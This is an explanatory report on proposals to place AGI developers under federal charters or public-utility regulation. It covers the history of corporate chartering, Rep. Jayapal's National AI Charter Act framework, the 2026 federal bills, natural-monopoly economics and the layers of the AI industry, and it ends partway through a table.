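# Federal Charters and Public-Utility Regulation for Developers of Artificial General Intelligence

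## Charters, licences and public utilities: what the terms mean

A federal charter is a grant by the United States Congress, or by an agency it empowers, that creates a corporation or permits one to operate and sets its purpose, powers and duties. A public utility is a business, usually in private hands, that must serve any customer on fair terms and whose regulator may control its prices, its investment and the entry of competitors. Some lawmakers and scholars want to bring developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) under one regime or the other. An AGI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI at or near the limit of current capability and aims to build systems that match or exceed human ability across most tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are examples, and policy documents usually call them frontier developers.

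Founders normally form an American company without federal involvement, by filing a short certificate with a state. They very often choose Delaware, wherever the business operates. Delaware lets them state the company's purpose as any lawful activity, so a bookseller can later start renting out computers without asking permission. The corporation lasts indefinitely, and its shareholders elect the board. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' returns. However, the founders choose that benefit, and the statute leaves its enforcement to shareholders with a large enough stake.

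A federal charter can go much further. Congress can name one purpose and forbid others, list the company's powers, reserve board seats for the President's appointees, set an expiry date, and specify grounds on which an official may revoke the charter. A Delaware certificate could in principle hold some of the same terms, but directors and shareholders can amend it by vote, whereas only Congress can change terms it has written into law.

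### Five degrees of public control

A licence, the lightest of the arrangements, is permission to carry on an activity. A rocket company needs one from the Federal Aviation Administration before a commercial launch, and the agency can ground a company that breaks the terms. The agency does not decide who owns the company, who sits on its board or what else it sells. Licensing can also arise without a licensing statute. In June 2026, an export-control order in practice made Anthropic withdraw a model from the public. LawAI, a legal research group, describes the order as the start of a de facto licensing regime.

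Opening a bank in the United States requires a charter, not just a licence. The charter comes from a state or, for a national bank, from the Comptroller of the Currency, a Treasury official. It creates a national bank as a legal entity and confines it to the business of banking. In return, the bank accepts prudential supervision, in which officials continuously examine its soundness, partly in confidence, and can order changes before it has broken any rule. Private shareholders still own the bank and elect its directors, and it sets most of its own prices.

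A price-regulated utility cannot freely choose its customers or set its prices. Consolidated Edison, which delivers electricity in New York City, must connect any customer in its territory who meets the standard terms, and a state commission approves what it charges. Under the usual method, rate-of-return regulation, the commission adds up the company's operating costs and allows a percentage return on its rate base, the capital it has invested in serving customers. With operating costs of $3 billion a year, a rate base of $10 billion and an allowed return of 7 per cent, prices should bring in $3 billion + (0.07 × $10 billion) = $3.7 billion a year. The traditional justification for this regulation is natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several.

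A government-sponsored enterprise belongs to private shareholders, but Congress charters it for a public purpose and gives it special privileges. Fannie Mae, which became privately owned in 1968, buys home loans from lenders so that they can lend again. Its charter bars it from making the loans itself. Its privileges included exemption from state and local income tax and a credit line at the Treasury. Before the federal takeover of 2008, the President appointed five of its directors.

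A government corporation has no private shareholders. The federal government owns all of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), for example, which Congress created in 1933 and which generates and sells electricity across parts of seven states.

| Arrangement and example | Who owns the company | Who appoints the board | Who sets prices | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence: a rocket company | Private shareholders | Shareholders | The company | The aviation agency can stop launches, but not dissolve the company |
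| Required charter: a national bank | Private shareholders | Shareholders | Mostly the bank | The Comptroller, by appointing a receiver |
| Price-regulated utility: Consolidated Edison | Private shareholders | Shareholders | A state commission approves them | The state can withdraw its right to serve, but someone must then run the wires |
| Government-sponsored enterprise: Fannie Mae before 2008 | Private shareholders | Shareholders for most seats, the President for five | The company | Congress |
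| Government corporation: the TVA | The federal government | The President, with the Senate's consent | Its own board | Congress |

The ranking is rough and does not hold in every column. A state commission controls Consolidated Edison's prices far more tightly than anyone controlled Fannie Mae's, while the TVA, the most public body in the table, sets its own electricity rates. So a proposal for "more public control" of AGI developers is incomplete unless it specifies what the public would control.

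### Rules for models and rules for companies

All five arrangements apply to a company, while much AI legislation applies to a model, the trained system itself. The two approaches cover different things. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for regulating the company.

Their main example of the other approach is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, assuming that training compute is a fair proxy for danger. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability by working longer on each question rather than through a vastly larger training run. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics and would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill.

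Even counting the operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute that generated synthetic training data, runs that failed and had to restart, or everything a model does after release if it keeps learning. These questions can be answered, but legislators would have to settle all of them in the statute, and the answers become outdated. A law could name dangerous properties directly instead of using compute as a proxy, but that gives developers a reason not to look for those properties.

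The argument most relevant to charters is that some of the worst failures come from a developer's conduct rather than from any model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish an internal committee meant to guard against such things. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drugs with banks. A pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, whereas a lapse in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. They liken frontier AI to banking, which seems right for a service that its developer keeps running and changing.

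Their sample rule would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion in a calendar year on developing broadly capable AI. A developer could try to evade it by splitting its spending among shell companies, but this looks manageable, since courts and bank regulators have long experience looking through such structures and only a handful of firms would need watching. A harder problem would arise if dangerous capabilities spread to cheap models built by small firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this, and maintain only that the largest developers would still need their own rules. A charter has the same gap, since it binds only the companies that must hold one.

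A government can regulate a company without chartering it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties, without endorsing any, from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo. A requirement to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board falls between the two. It would set a small part of the company's internal constitution, as a charter does, but would leave the company's purpose and ownership alone.

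### What Congress and the developers proposed in 2026

The main federal bills and the developers' own plans stop well short of a charter. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) report in *US Federal* that it would make large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire federally licensed verifiers to audit them twice a year. It would also override state laws on model development for three years. In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Baeza Garcia (2026) traces to the draft in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill combines the two kinds of trigger, covering developers with a model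 above 10²⁶ operations and setting their duties by their size. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a framework and pay for a yearly outside audit of whether it follows that framework. For developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed verifier must also judge, at least every six months, whether the framework is adequate.

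The developers' proposals share many elements and differ mostly on who can stop a release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) accepts mandatory federal evaluation of the most capable models before release, but the evaluator could only recommend changes, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. Khan (2026), in a commentary with the same title, points out that such an evaluation is only as strong as the agency's staffing. Anthropic (2026) would require public risk reports every six months, reviewed by outside evaluators, and offers lawmakers several ways to let an agency or a court block a dangerous model. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) prefers an industry-funded standards body overseen by a federal agency, with yearly audits that at first check only procedure. Its precedents include the Financial Industry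 Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body in July, and *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a news report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

None of these proposals is a federal charter or public-utility regulation. A developer that complied with all of them would keep its state certificate and choose its own directors. It could still set its own prices, refuse customers and enter any other lawful business. The nearest thing to a charter is a registration rule in the FRONTIER Act, under which a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file at the Commerce Department. But the statement contains little beyond names, addresses, major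 owners and contacts, and the rule gives the department no ground for rejecting a complete one. The bill also includes a stronger emergency power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model, or its use, on finding an imminent risk that it will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The order would apply to the model and would not dissolve the company. Anthropic lists a stronger remedy among its options, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects its violations, which would work much like a suspended licence.

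*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes binding federal safety standards and a standing team of examiners modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. This would be prudential supervision without a charter, so the examiners could find a developer's practices unsound but could not threaten its existence as a company.

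### The questions for each historical case

No AGI developer has yet operated under a federal charter or as a public utility, so the evidence has to come from other industries. One question for each is whether the institution kept to its mission or gradually came to serve another purpose, which is called mission drift. Mission drift matters because the usual reason for chartering an AGI developer is to hold it to a public purpose that its investors might prefer to ignore.

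Control of the institution is a separate issue, and it can go wrong in two ways. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator systematically serves the industry it regulates at the public's expense. Political control exists when elected officials or their appointees can steer a company's decisions for ends outside its legal mandate. A remedy for one can worsen the other. For example, giving presidential appointees seats on a board may reduce shareholders' control over it but increase the White House's.

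The effects on innovation and safety also need separate answers. A company with no rivals and a steady return may be able to afford long research and careful maintenance, or it may neglect both.

The last question about each case is which features the institution shares with an AGI developer. An electricity company's wires last for decades and most of its customers cannot switch to another set, whereas an AGI developer replaces its main product within months and has rivals at home and abroad. An outcome that depended on long-lived wires or captive customers is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with an AGI developer.

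## Requiring a federal charter: from the Progressive Era to the National AI Charter Act

On 1 October 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, released a framework for a National AI Charter Act, which would bar AI companies from doing business in the United States without a federal charter. As of late November, nobody had introduced the framework as a bill.

At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, James Madison moved to let Congress grant charters of incorporation, but the motion lost by eight states to three. *The Federal Option* (Simmons, 2021) counts twenty bills related to federal chartering that members of Congress introduced between 1903 and 1914, none of which passed. Outside finance, Congress has never required companies in general to hold a federal charter.

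Simmons distinguishes a federal charter, which replaces or overrides a company's state charter, from a federal licence, which leaves the state charter alone and adds conditions for trading across state lines. Reformers often used the two words loosely, and a licence with enough conditions can do most of what a charter does.

### From the trusts to the New Deal

The first proposals responded to the wave of mergers around 1900. In 1901 bankers assembled U.S. Steel, the first American company with a capitalisation above $1 billion. Many of the merged companies, known as trusts, were incorporated in New Jersey, and other states could do little about them. William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic candidate for president in 1896 and 1900, had already proposed in 1899 that a company should need federal permission to operate outside its home state and should lose that permission if it attempted a monopoly.

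In 1903 Congress created the Bureau of Corporations to investigate companies. The bureau could compel them to testify but could not order them to change anything. Its first commissioner, James Garfield, recommended in 1904 that Congress bar corporations from interstate trade unless they held a federal licence or franchise. The government would set conditions on how each company organised and managed itself, demand regular reports, and withdraw the licence from lawbreakers, who could appeal to the courts. President Theodore Roosevelt called for federal supervision in 1905, arguing that only a government with jurisdiction everywhere the corporations did business could supervise them. Congress did not act on Garfield's recommendation. Many lawmakers doubted that its power over interstate commerce extended to manufacturing, and in 1906 Congress turned to railway rates instead.

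By 1908 some of the pressure came from business. The Supreme Court had read the Sherman Act, the antitrust law of 1890, as forbidding every agreement that restrained trade, however reasonable, and in February 1908 it applied the law to a union's boycott. Representative William Hepburn then introduced a bill that would have let a corporation register with the Bureau of Corporations, disclose its finances and submit its contracts for review. If the commissioner raised no objection to a contract, the government could prosecute only if the contract restrained trade unreasonably. Manufacturers attacked the bill because it also eased the law for unions, while union leaders thought it gave them too little. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported against the plan in 1909.

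President Taft went further and asked for true federal incorporation in a message of January 1910. His Attorney General drafted the text, and the chairmen of the two judiciary committees sponsored it as the Clark-Parker bills. Incorporation would have been voluntary. A company that chose it would be protected from state interference, but it could issue shares only for their full value in cash or property, would have to report regularly to the Department of Commerce and Labor, and generally could not own shares in other companies. Reformers suspected the bills would protect the trusts, defenders of states' rights objected to the loss of state power, and many companies were content with existing state law. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the Sherman Act prohibited only unreasonable restraints of trade, which removed much of the reason for businesses to want the bills. In 1914 Congress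 created the Federal Trade Commission, which absorbed the bureau.

The Depression revived the idea. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the industrial codes through which the Roosevelt administration had set labour standards, and Senator Joseph O'Mahoney, a Wyoming Democrat, looked for another way to impose them. In 1937 he and William Borah, an Idaho Republican, sponsored bills that would have required corporations in interstate commerce to hold a federal licence, under a system run by the Federal Trade Commission. Licensed companies could not employ children or underpay women, and would have to accept collective bargaining. The bills also regulated share ownership and directors' duties. They received hearings but no vote. Congress dealt with labour standards in separate statutes, most notably the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, and in the same year set up a committee under O'Mahoney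 to study economic concentration. The committee's final report recommended national charters in 1941, but the country was at war by the end of that year.

### Do states compete to be lax?

All these reformers complained that states had a motive to write weak corporate law, because a state earns fees from each company it charters and the company can then do business in any state. New Jersey's history supports their complaint. In 1913 Governor Woodrow Wilson had the state tighten its law, and companies moved to Delaware, which had largely copied New Jersey's older, looser statute. Delaware has chartered the most companies ever since, and according to Simmons it is home to more than 60 per cent of publicly traded American companies.

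William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, turned the complaint into a theory in 1974. He argued that managers in practice decide where a company incorporates, so a state that depends on incorporation fees will offer rules managers like, such as weak duties to shareholders, and any state that refuses will lose the business. Justice Louis Brandeis had described the same contest in 1933 as a race "not of diligence but of laxity". Cary proposed federal minimum standards that every state would have to respect, rather than federal chartering.

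Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied in 1977 that Cary had left out how investors would respond. If Delaware law let managers enrich themselves at shareholders' expense, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies, and those companies would raise capital on worse terms than their rivals. Their low share prices would also attract buyers, who would take over the companies and dismiss the managers. Winter therefore expected managers who wanted to keep their jobs to choose a state whose law made their companies' shares more valuable, and he expected states to compete to supply such law.

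The two theories differ on whether investors notice legal terms and price them, and on whether takeovers threaten managers. Simmons finds both too simple, and cites Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar's finding that no state except Delaware made much effort to attract public companies. Simmons also reports the view that Delaware's main rival is the federal government, because Delaware lawmakers know that Congress could take corporate law away from them. Other states have since begun to compete seriously. Tesla moved its legal home to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware court struck down its chief executive's pay package. In 2025 Delaware amended its law to protect deals with controlling shareholders from some legal challenges. These events seem to fit Cary's account better than Winter's, although a defender of Winter could point out that Tesla's shareholders voted for the move.

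Cary and Winter were arguing about whether state law protects shareholders from managers, but the harms that worry AI legislators, such as help with a biological weapon, fall mostly on people who own no shares. Investors have little reason to value a company less for a risk that others bear, so even if Winter is entirely right, competition between states would not produce rules against it. Such rules have to be imposed from outside, though ordinary safety legislation can do that without changing the corporate charter. Simmons also notes in passing a drawback of a single federal regime, which is that companies can leave Delaware if its courts decline but cannot opt out of a federal regulator.

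### From Nader to Warren

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, with Mark Green and Joel Seligman, made the fullest modern case for compulsory chartering in *Taming the Giant Corporation* (1976). Investigators had recently found that dozens of large companies had made illegal campaign contributions or paid foreign bribes, often without their boards' knowledge. The plan covered about 700 industrial, retail and transport companies, those with annual sales above $250 million or more than 10,000 employees. Each would have a full-time board of outsiders, with each director responsible for a field such as employee welfare or the environment. Managers would face personal liability, and companies would have to disclose much more about their social and environmental effects. The plan's stricter antitrust rules gave business another reason to fight it. Congress held hearings but never adopted the plan.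 Instead, Congress passed a law against foreign bribery in 1977, and the New York Stock Exchange soon required listed companies to have audit committees of independent directors.

Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, introduced in 2018 after a large corporate tax cut and a surge in share buybacks, would have required companies with more than $1 billion in annual receipts to obtain a charter from a new office in the Commerce Department. Their directors would have had to weigh the interests of workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders, and employees would have elected at least 40 per cent of the board. Political spending would have needed the approval of three-quarters of both directors and shareholders. The Republican-controlled Senate did not take up the bill.

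Opposition from companies partly explains this record. In several of these episodes, Congress also passed a narrower law that addressed the most pressing complaint, and support for a charter faded. Simmons argues that chartering proposals usually succeed indirectly, when lawmakers adopt parts of them separately and the threat of a charter makes companies more willing to accept milder rules. That claim is hard to test, since some of the narrower laws would probably have passed anyway. If it is right, proposing a federal charter for AI developers may mainly influence bills that do not require one.

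### What the National AI Charter Act would require

The Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) describes the plan as a combination of two existing regimes. The plan takes continuous oversight and the separation of business lines from national bank charters, and pre-release federal testing from controls on nuclear materials and dangerous weapons. Jayapal attributes privacy violations, harm to children, job losses and dangerous models to concentrated markets and surveillance-based business models, so the plan would address all of them in one charter.

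Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a trade news article, gives the most detailed public account of the act's terms. Congress itself would approve charters for AI companies worth $1 billion or more. A new National AI Charter Authority would approve charters for smaller companies, run the testing and check compliance. Charter fees would fund the Authority, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years.

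Requiring approval by Congress would revive a practice that the states abandoned. In the early nineteenth century, state legislatures granted charters one company at a time, often for short terms, and the threat of nonrenewal gave them power over companies. Granting charters individually also invited bribery and favouritism, and over the century most states moved to general laws that let anyone who met the stated conditions incorporate. Under Jayapal's plan, the largest AI developers would depend on company-specific votes. If approval takes the form of an ordinary statute, it needs both chambers and normally the President's signature, so a company could lose its business because a minority in the Senate held up the bill.

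The ten-year term makes this power much stronger, because the company must close if Congress does not renew its charter. Both of the early central banks ceased to be federal institutions when their twenty-year charters expired. A charter with no end date lasts until someone revokes it, which is rare for large companies. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers, but the state almost never does this to a large working business, because customers and employees would suffer too. A deadline would give Congress leverage over a developer that had neglected safety, but Congress could also use it to punish a developer whose chatbot had displeased the majority party.

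Several terms would govern how the company is run. It would have to recognise a union and bargain with it. Its board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and an independent chief safety officer would report to the board. Three directors cannot outvote the rest of a board of nine, but they can read its papers and ask difficult questions, which may be valuable at a company that keeps most of its safety decisions secret. Much depends on who chooses these directors. If the President picked the public-interest advocate, for example, the White House would have a source of inside information on every large developer.

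Executives would also sign certifications of safety and compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, already makes chief executives certify their companies' financial reports. That works tolerably well because accountants share detailed standards for a correct report, but no comparable standard exists for a safe AI model. Perjury requires a knowing falsehood, so an executive who sincerely believed a vague statement would be hard to convict. The certifications would probably be most useful for specific facts, such as whether the company ran a promised test or reported a security breach.

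The separation rules are the most disruptive part. A company could own AI infrastructure (chips and data centres) or AI systems, but not both. Jayapal argues that chip and cloud companies could otherwise control the models that depend on them. A chartered company would also have to stay out of social media and internet search, and could not own a bank, drug maker or retailer, among other businesses. The framework would prohibit shared directors, cross-equity stakes and exclusive bundling deals. As written, the ban on equity stakes appears to cover Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic. Such a breakup would reduce the power of a few conglomerates, but its effect on safety is less clear, because independent developers could race each other just as hard, with less money from other businesses to fall back on.

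High-risk systems would have to pass safety tests in isolated government facilities and receive federal approval before release. Officials and certified nonprofits could keep testing them once they are in use. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal writes that the law would ban any model that could escape human control, help build weapons of mass destruction or facilitate crime. The ban on models that could facilitate crime is too broad to apply literally, because almost any capable writing tool can help a fraudster. To enforce it, the government would have to decide how much help is too much. Unless the final bill covers internal use, a developer could also use a dangerous model inside the company before it is approved.

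In an emergency, federal safety inspectors could order a company to shut a system down, and each company would have to maintain the means to do so. This is technically simple for a model that runs on the developer's servers, although hospitals and other customers that rely on the model would lose it immediately. A shutdown order does not work for open-weight models, because anyone can download the files and run them on private hardware. If the separation rule bars AI companies from owning data centres, some of the shutdown switches will be in another company's buildings, so that company would also have to be legally required to obey inspectors.

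Federal, state and local laws would continue to apply, and breaking them would also violate the charter, so a company could lose its business in addition to facing the existing penalties. Executives could face criminal consequences for reckless or repeated offences. A separate Monopoly Data Tax would take some of what technology companies have earned by tracking people and pay it directly to all Americans. Jayapal's article lists data on locations, searches and shopping habits among the sources of this income, but gives no tax rate. The tax would need a way to separate tracking income from other advertising income. It would presumably fall more heavily on Google and Meta than on OpenAI or Anthropic, which have earned most of their revenue from subscriptions and business customers.

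The framework would not replace state corporate law, so it is closer to a federal licence than to a federal charter in Simmons's sense, and OpenAI would presumably still be a Delaware corporation. But it would set so many of a company's internal arrangements and permitted businesses that the difference is mostly formal. Warren's bill also used a billion-dollar threshold.

| | Accountable Capitalism Act (2018) | National AI Charter Act framework (2026) |
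|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than $1 billion in annual receipts, in any industry | Every AI company; those worth $1 billion or more go to Congress |
| Who grants the charter | An office in the Commerce Department | Congress, or a new Authority for smaller companies |
| Board | Employees elect at least 40 per cent | Seats for a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate |
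| Revocation | The office may revoke after a state attorney general petitions over repeated, egregious illegality; the company has a year to appeal to Congress | Shutdown for companies that do not comply; reapproval every ten years |
| Enforcement | Shareholder suits over directors' duties; state petitions | Federal inspectors, emergency shutdown orders, perjury and other criminal liability; existing laws still apply |

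Warren's 2018 bill would have changed whose interests directors must consider but left companies to choose their products, while Jayapal's 2026 framework regulates a company's products, its structure and its right to continue. Warren's bill also required a record of serious illegality before a charter could be revoked. Under Jayapal's framework, the government might be able to refuse renewal without finding any wrongdoing, unless the bill, once drafted, requires such a finding. Imposing such terms on existing companies raises constitutional as well as political questions.

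### Who would need a charter

Broadband Breakfast points out that the framework does not define "AI company", so the requirement could cover a hospital that adapts a downloaded model to summarise patient records as well as OpenAI. Most of the difficulty comes from large companies with several lines of business.

Amazon, whose headquarters are in Jayapal's district, rents out data centres, offers other companies' AI models through a service called Bedrock, and trains its own models, called Nova. It is also one of the world's largest retailers. If only companies that train models count as AI companies, Amazon could give up Nova and keep the rest. If companies that offer other companies' models also count, it would have to give up Bedrock too, or sell its retail business and data centres.

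The charter's effect on Google would depend on which part of the company it applies to. Google builds its Gemini models in a division, Google DeepMind, trains them on its own chips in its own data centres, and uses them in its search engine. If the charter applies to Alphabet, the parent company, Alphabet must either leave AI or sell search and the data centres. If it applies only to the unit that builds the models, Alphabet could move that unit into a subsidiary with its own charter, board and union director, and still own all the shares. The ban on cross-equity stakes might rule that out, but only if the final text treats a parent's ownership of its own subsidiary as such a stake. Bank law addresses this problem by regulating the holding company as well as the bank, and an AI statute would probably need something similar.

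The $1 billion threshold also raises the problem of measuring a company's worth. Stock markets value Alphabet every day but don't value Google DeepMind separately. Private start-ups get a valuation only when they raise money, and the figure depends partly on the terms of the deal. A start-up that raised money at a valuation of $950 million in March and $1.1 billion in September would pass from the Authority to Congress between the two, and a fall in share price could return a listed company to the Authority. A drafter could reduce this switching by averaging valuations over several years and adding a grace period, but Congress would still have many companies to review. By 2025 investors had already valued several hundred AI start-ups at $1 billion or more, while Congress passes only a few hundred laws in a two-year term. It could approve companies in batches, but it would then be relying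 on someone else's examination of each one, most likely the Authority's.

Lawmakers have proposed other criteria for deciding which companies to regulate. The bipartisan House draft of June 2026 places its binding duties on developers that have trained the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would transfer half of the shares of large AI companies to a public fund, lists activities such as running AI data centres or selling AI services and requires $200 million in related annual receipts. Listing activities is clearer than leaving the term open, though this list includes data-centre operators that may never train a model. Neither measure would cover a developer with no sales.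 Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, reached a valuation of $32 billion in 2025 without a product. A valuation threshold would cover such a company, but it would also cover a billion-dollar business whose work carries little risk, such as transcribing meetings.

Training compute looks more technical, but it has become a less reliable measure. The FRONTIER Act, like California's vetoed bill before it, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic reported in December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer. A charter requirement tied to that number could miss a company that trained only such models, however capable they were. Lowering the number would help only until training became more efficient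 again. Total spending on AI development, which Ball and Ramakrishnan use in their sample rule, seems the best available measure for identifying AGI developers. It includes failed runs and experiments as well as the final model, it does not depend on investor sentiment, and companies already record most of it in their accounts. A rule based on spending would also need a test of what a company's models can do, to catch a newcomer that spends little but builds dangerous models.

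None of these lines works well for foreign developers. The framework would apply to companies that do business in the United States. A Chinese company that publishes an open-weight model and sells nothing to Americans might not need a charter, while an American start-up that released the same model would need one. Congress could restrict the use of unchartered models instead of their sale, but it would then be regulating every business and university that downloads one.

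### Supporters and critics

The framework seems to have drawn little published comment. On *Organized Money*, a podcast of the left-leaning magazine *The American Prospect*, Dayen (2026) presented corporate charters as an old but reliable method of regulation and interviewed Jayapal about why the country needs new rules if it does not enforce the ones it has. Her office's partial answer is that the framework would confirm in advance how existing laws apply to AI and attach mandatory consequences to breaking them, so prosecutors would not have to win each point in court. Clearer law and heavier penalties help an agency that wants to act, but they help less if the agency lacks staff or political backing. An official who hesitates to fine a company may also hesitate even more to close it.

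On 23 September two of Jayapal's natural allies, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, announced a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for the technology, as ABC News reported in *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Jayapal's plan would let development continue under conditions. The two plans could coexist if the law banned some systems and chartered the companies that build the rest, but their sponsors are competing for the same votes and attention.

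Hanley had already defended the general principle in *Pass Corporate Chartering Power to Washington* (2021), arguing that moving the power to charter companies from the states to the federal government could democratise the economy. Simmons opposed the idea in the same year. Simmons's objections included the practical difficulty of the change, the risk that capital would move abroad, and the politicisation of companies' internal affairs. The last objection applies more strongly to Jayapal's plan than to the ones Simmons discussed, because Jayapal's plan gives Congress a recurring vote on individual companies.

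Simmons does allow for a federal charter in a few special cases, such as when a company accepts a federal bailout or other significant government support. The charter would then be part of an exchange, as it was in Taft's bill, which offered companies protection from the states. Jayapal's framework offers no comparable benefit, since a chartered developer would still face every state AI law. The House draft offers one, a three-year override of state laws on model development, though it requires far less of developers.

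## Proposals to regulate AI as a public utility

Utility regulation would control how an AGI developer treats customers and rivals, without changing its charter, board or purpose. Ganesh Sitaraman, who directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research centre, has done the most to develop the idea. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) matches utility rules to the parts of the industry they would suit. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, October 2026) addresses the more basic question of what makes a business a utility.

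American law has treated railways, telephones and banks as utilities, and at times also slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shod horses. Sitaraman finds that these businesses share overlapping features but fit no strict set of criteria. Most supplied something that other businesses needed to operate. They sold services, which customers cannot resell, so customers depended on the provider. Their markets also had features that limited competition, such as high switching costs, a network that grew more valuable with each user, or costs that favoured a single supplier.

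AI models resemble a public utility in that programmers, lawyers and doctors all build work on them. A model that runs on the developer's servers is a service, while an open-weight model is closer to a good, and its developer has little control over anyone who has downloaded it. Network effects are weaker than for telephones, because a chatbot does not become much more useful to one person when the neighbours use it too. The case for treating models as a utility therefore depends heavily on costs.

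### Natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all the demand at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. This does not depend on how many firms currently sell in the market, so a market with five sellers can be a natural monopoly.

Suppose, hypothetically, that training a model costs $10 billion a year, answering a query costs a fifth of a cent, and customers want 5 trillion queries a year. One developer would spend $10 billion on training and $10 billion on answering, or 0.4 cents a query. Two developers with equally good models would together spend $20 billion on training and $10 billion on answering, or 0.6 cents a query. In general, if *n* developers each spend *F* on training and *c* per query, answering *Q* queries costs them *nF + cQ* in total, which is lowest when *n* is 1.

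Each of those two developers could win customers by undercutting the other until the price fell to 0.2 cents, the cost of answering one more query. At that price, neither would recover any of its training costs. One would probably leave the market or sell out eventually, and the survivor could then charge well above 0.4 cents. The traditional remedy is to accept a single supplier, because its costs are lower, and regulate its price.

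The argument is much weaker when demand is larger. At 50 trillion queries, one developer spends $110 billion and two spend $120 billion. The market still meets the definition of a natural monopoly, but the second developer raises total spending by only 9 per cent, and competition would offset that increase if it cut running costs by a tenth. The developers' models may also differ. If one is better at programming and another at law, they are not the same product, and the calculation above no longer applies.

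Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly, even on a narrow economic definition. In late 2026, the market for models does not yet look like a natural monopoly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all near the frontier, and the best open-weight models are some months behind. A business that does not need the newest model can download an open-weight model, which limits what the leaders can charge for last year's abilities.

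The number of developers is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because investors have been paying for the duplication. OpenAI and Anthropic each lost billions of dollars while building competing models. *After the AI Crash*, a March 2026 white paper summarised on the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* page, warns that trillions of dollars of AI investment could end in an economy-wide crash. If the money ran out, some developers would probably close or merge.

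Sitaraman's own test is looser and includes natural oligopoly, in which a few firms can efficiently serve the whole market. The market for frontier models seems to fit that description. The market for large passenger aircraft also fits it, but no commission sets aircraft prices.

### The four layers of the industry

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. The model layer includes the training data and the means of reaching a model, usually an application programming interface (API) that lets another company's software send queries and receive answers. When they wrote, ChatGPT relied on all four layers. The application sent a user's question to OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which ran in Microsoft's data centres on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made.

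The lower layers are more concentrated than the model layer. Reports from 2023 put Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics chips between 80 and 95 per cent. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines needed for the smallest chips, at up to $200 million each. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing. New chip factories and data centres take years to build, so these positions look more durable than a lead in models.

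Cloud companies have also used their position to favor partners. According to *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan 2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that one large provider had put a start-up behind the provider's partner, a big model developer, in the queue for leading chips. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on cloud companies and have taken investment from them, so utility rules for the cloud might protect these two developers as much as restrain them.

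The tools that Narechania and Sitaraman suggest differ by layer:

| Layer | Main suppliers | Suggested tools |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, TSMC, ASML | Public investment in factories; equal treatment of customers while chips are scarce |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Separation from the layers above; equal access at published prices; easier switching; a public or cooperative cloud |
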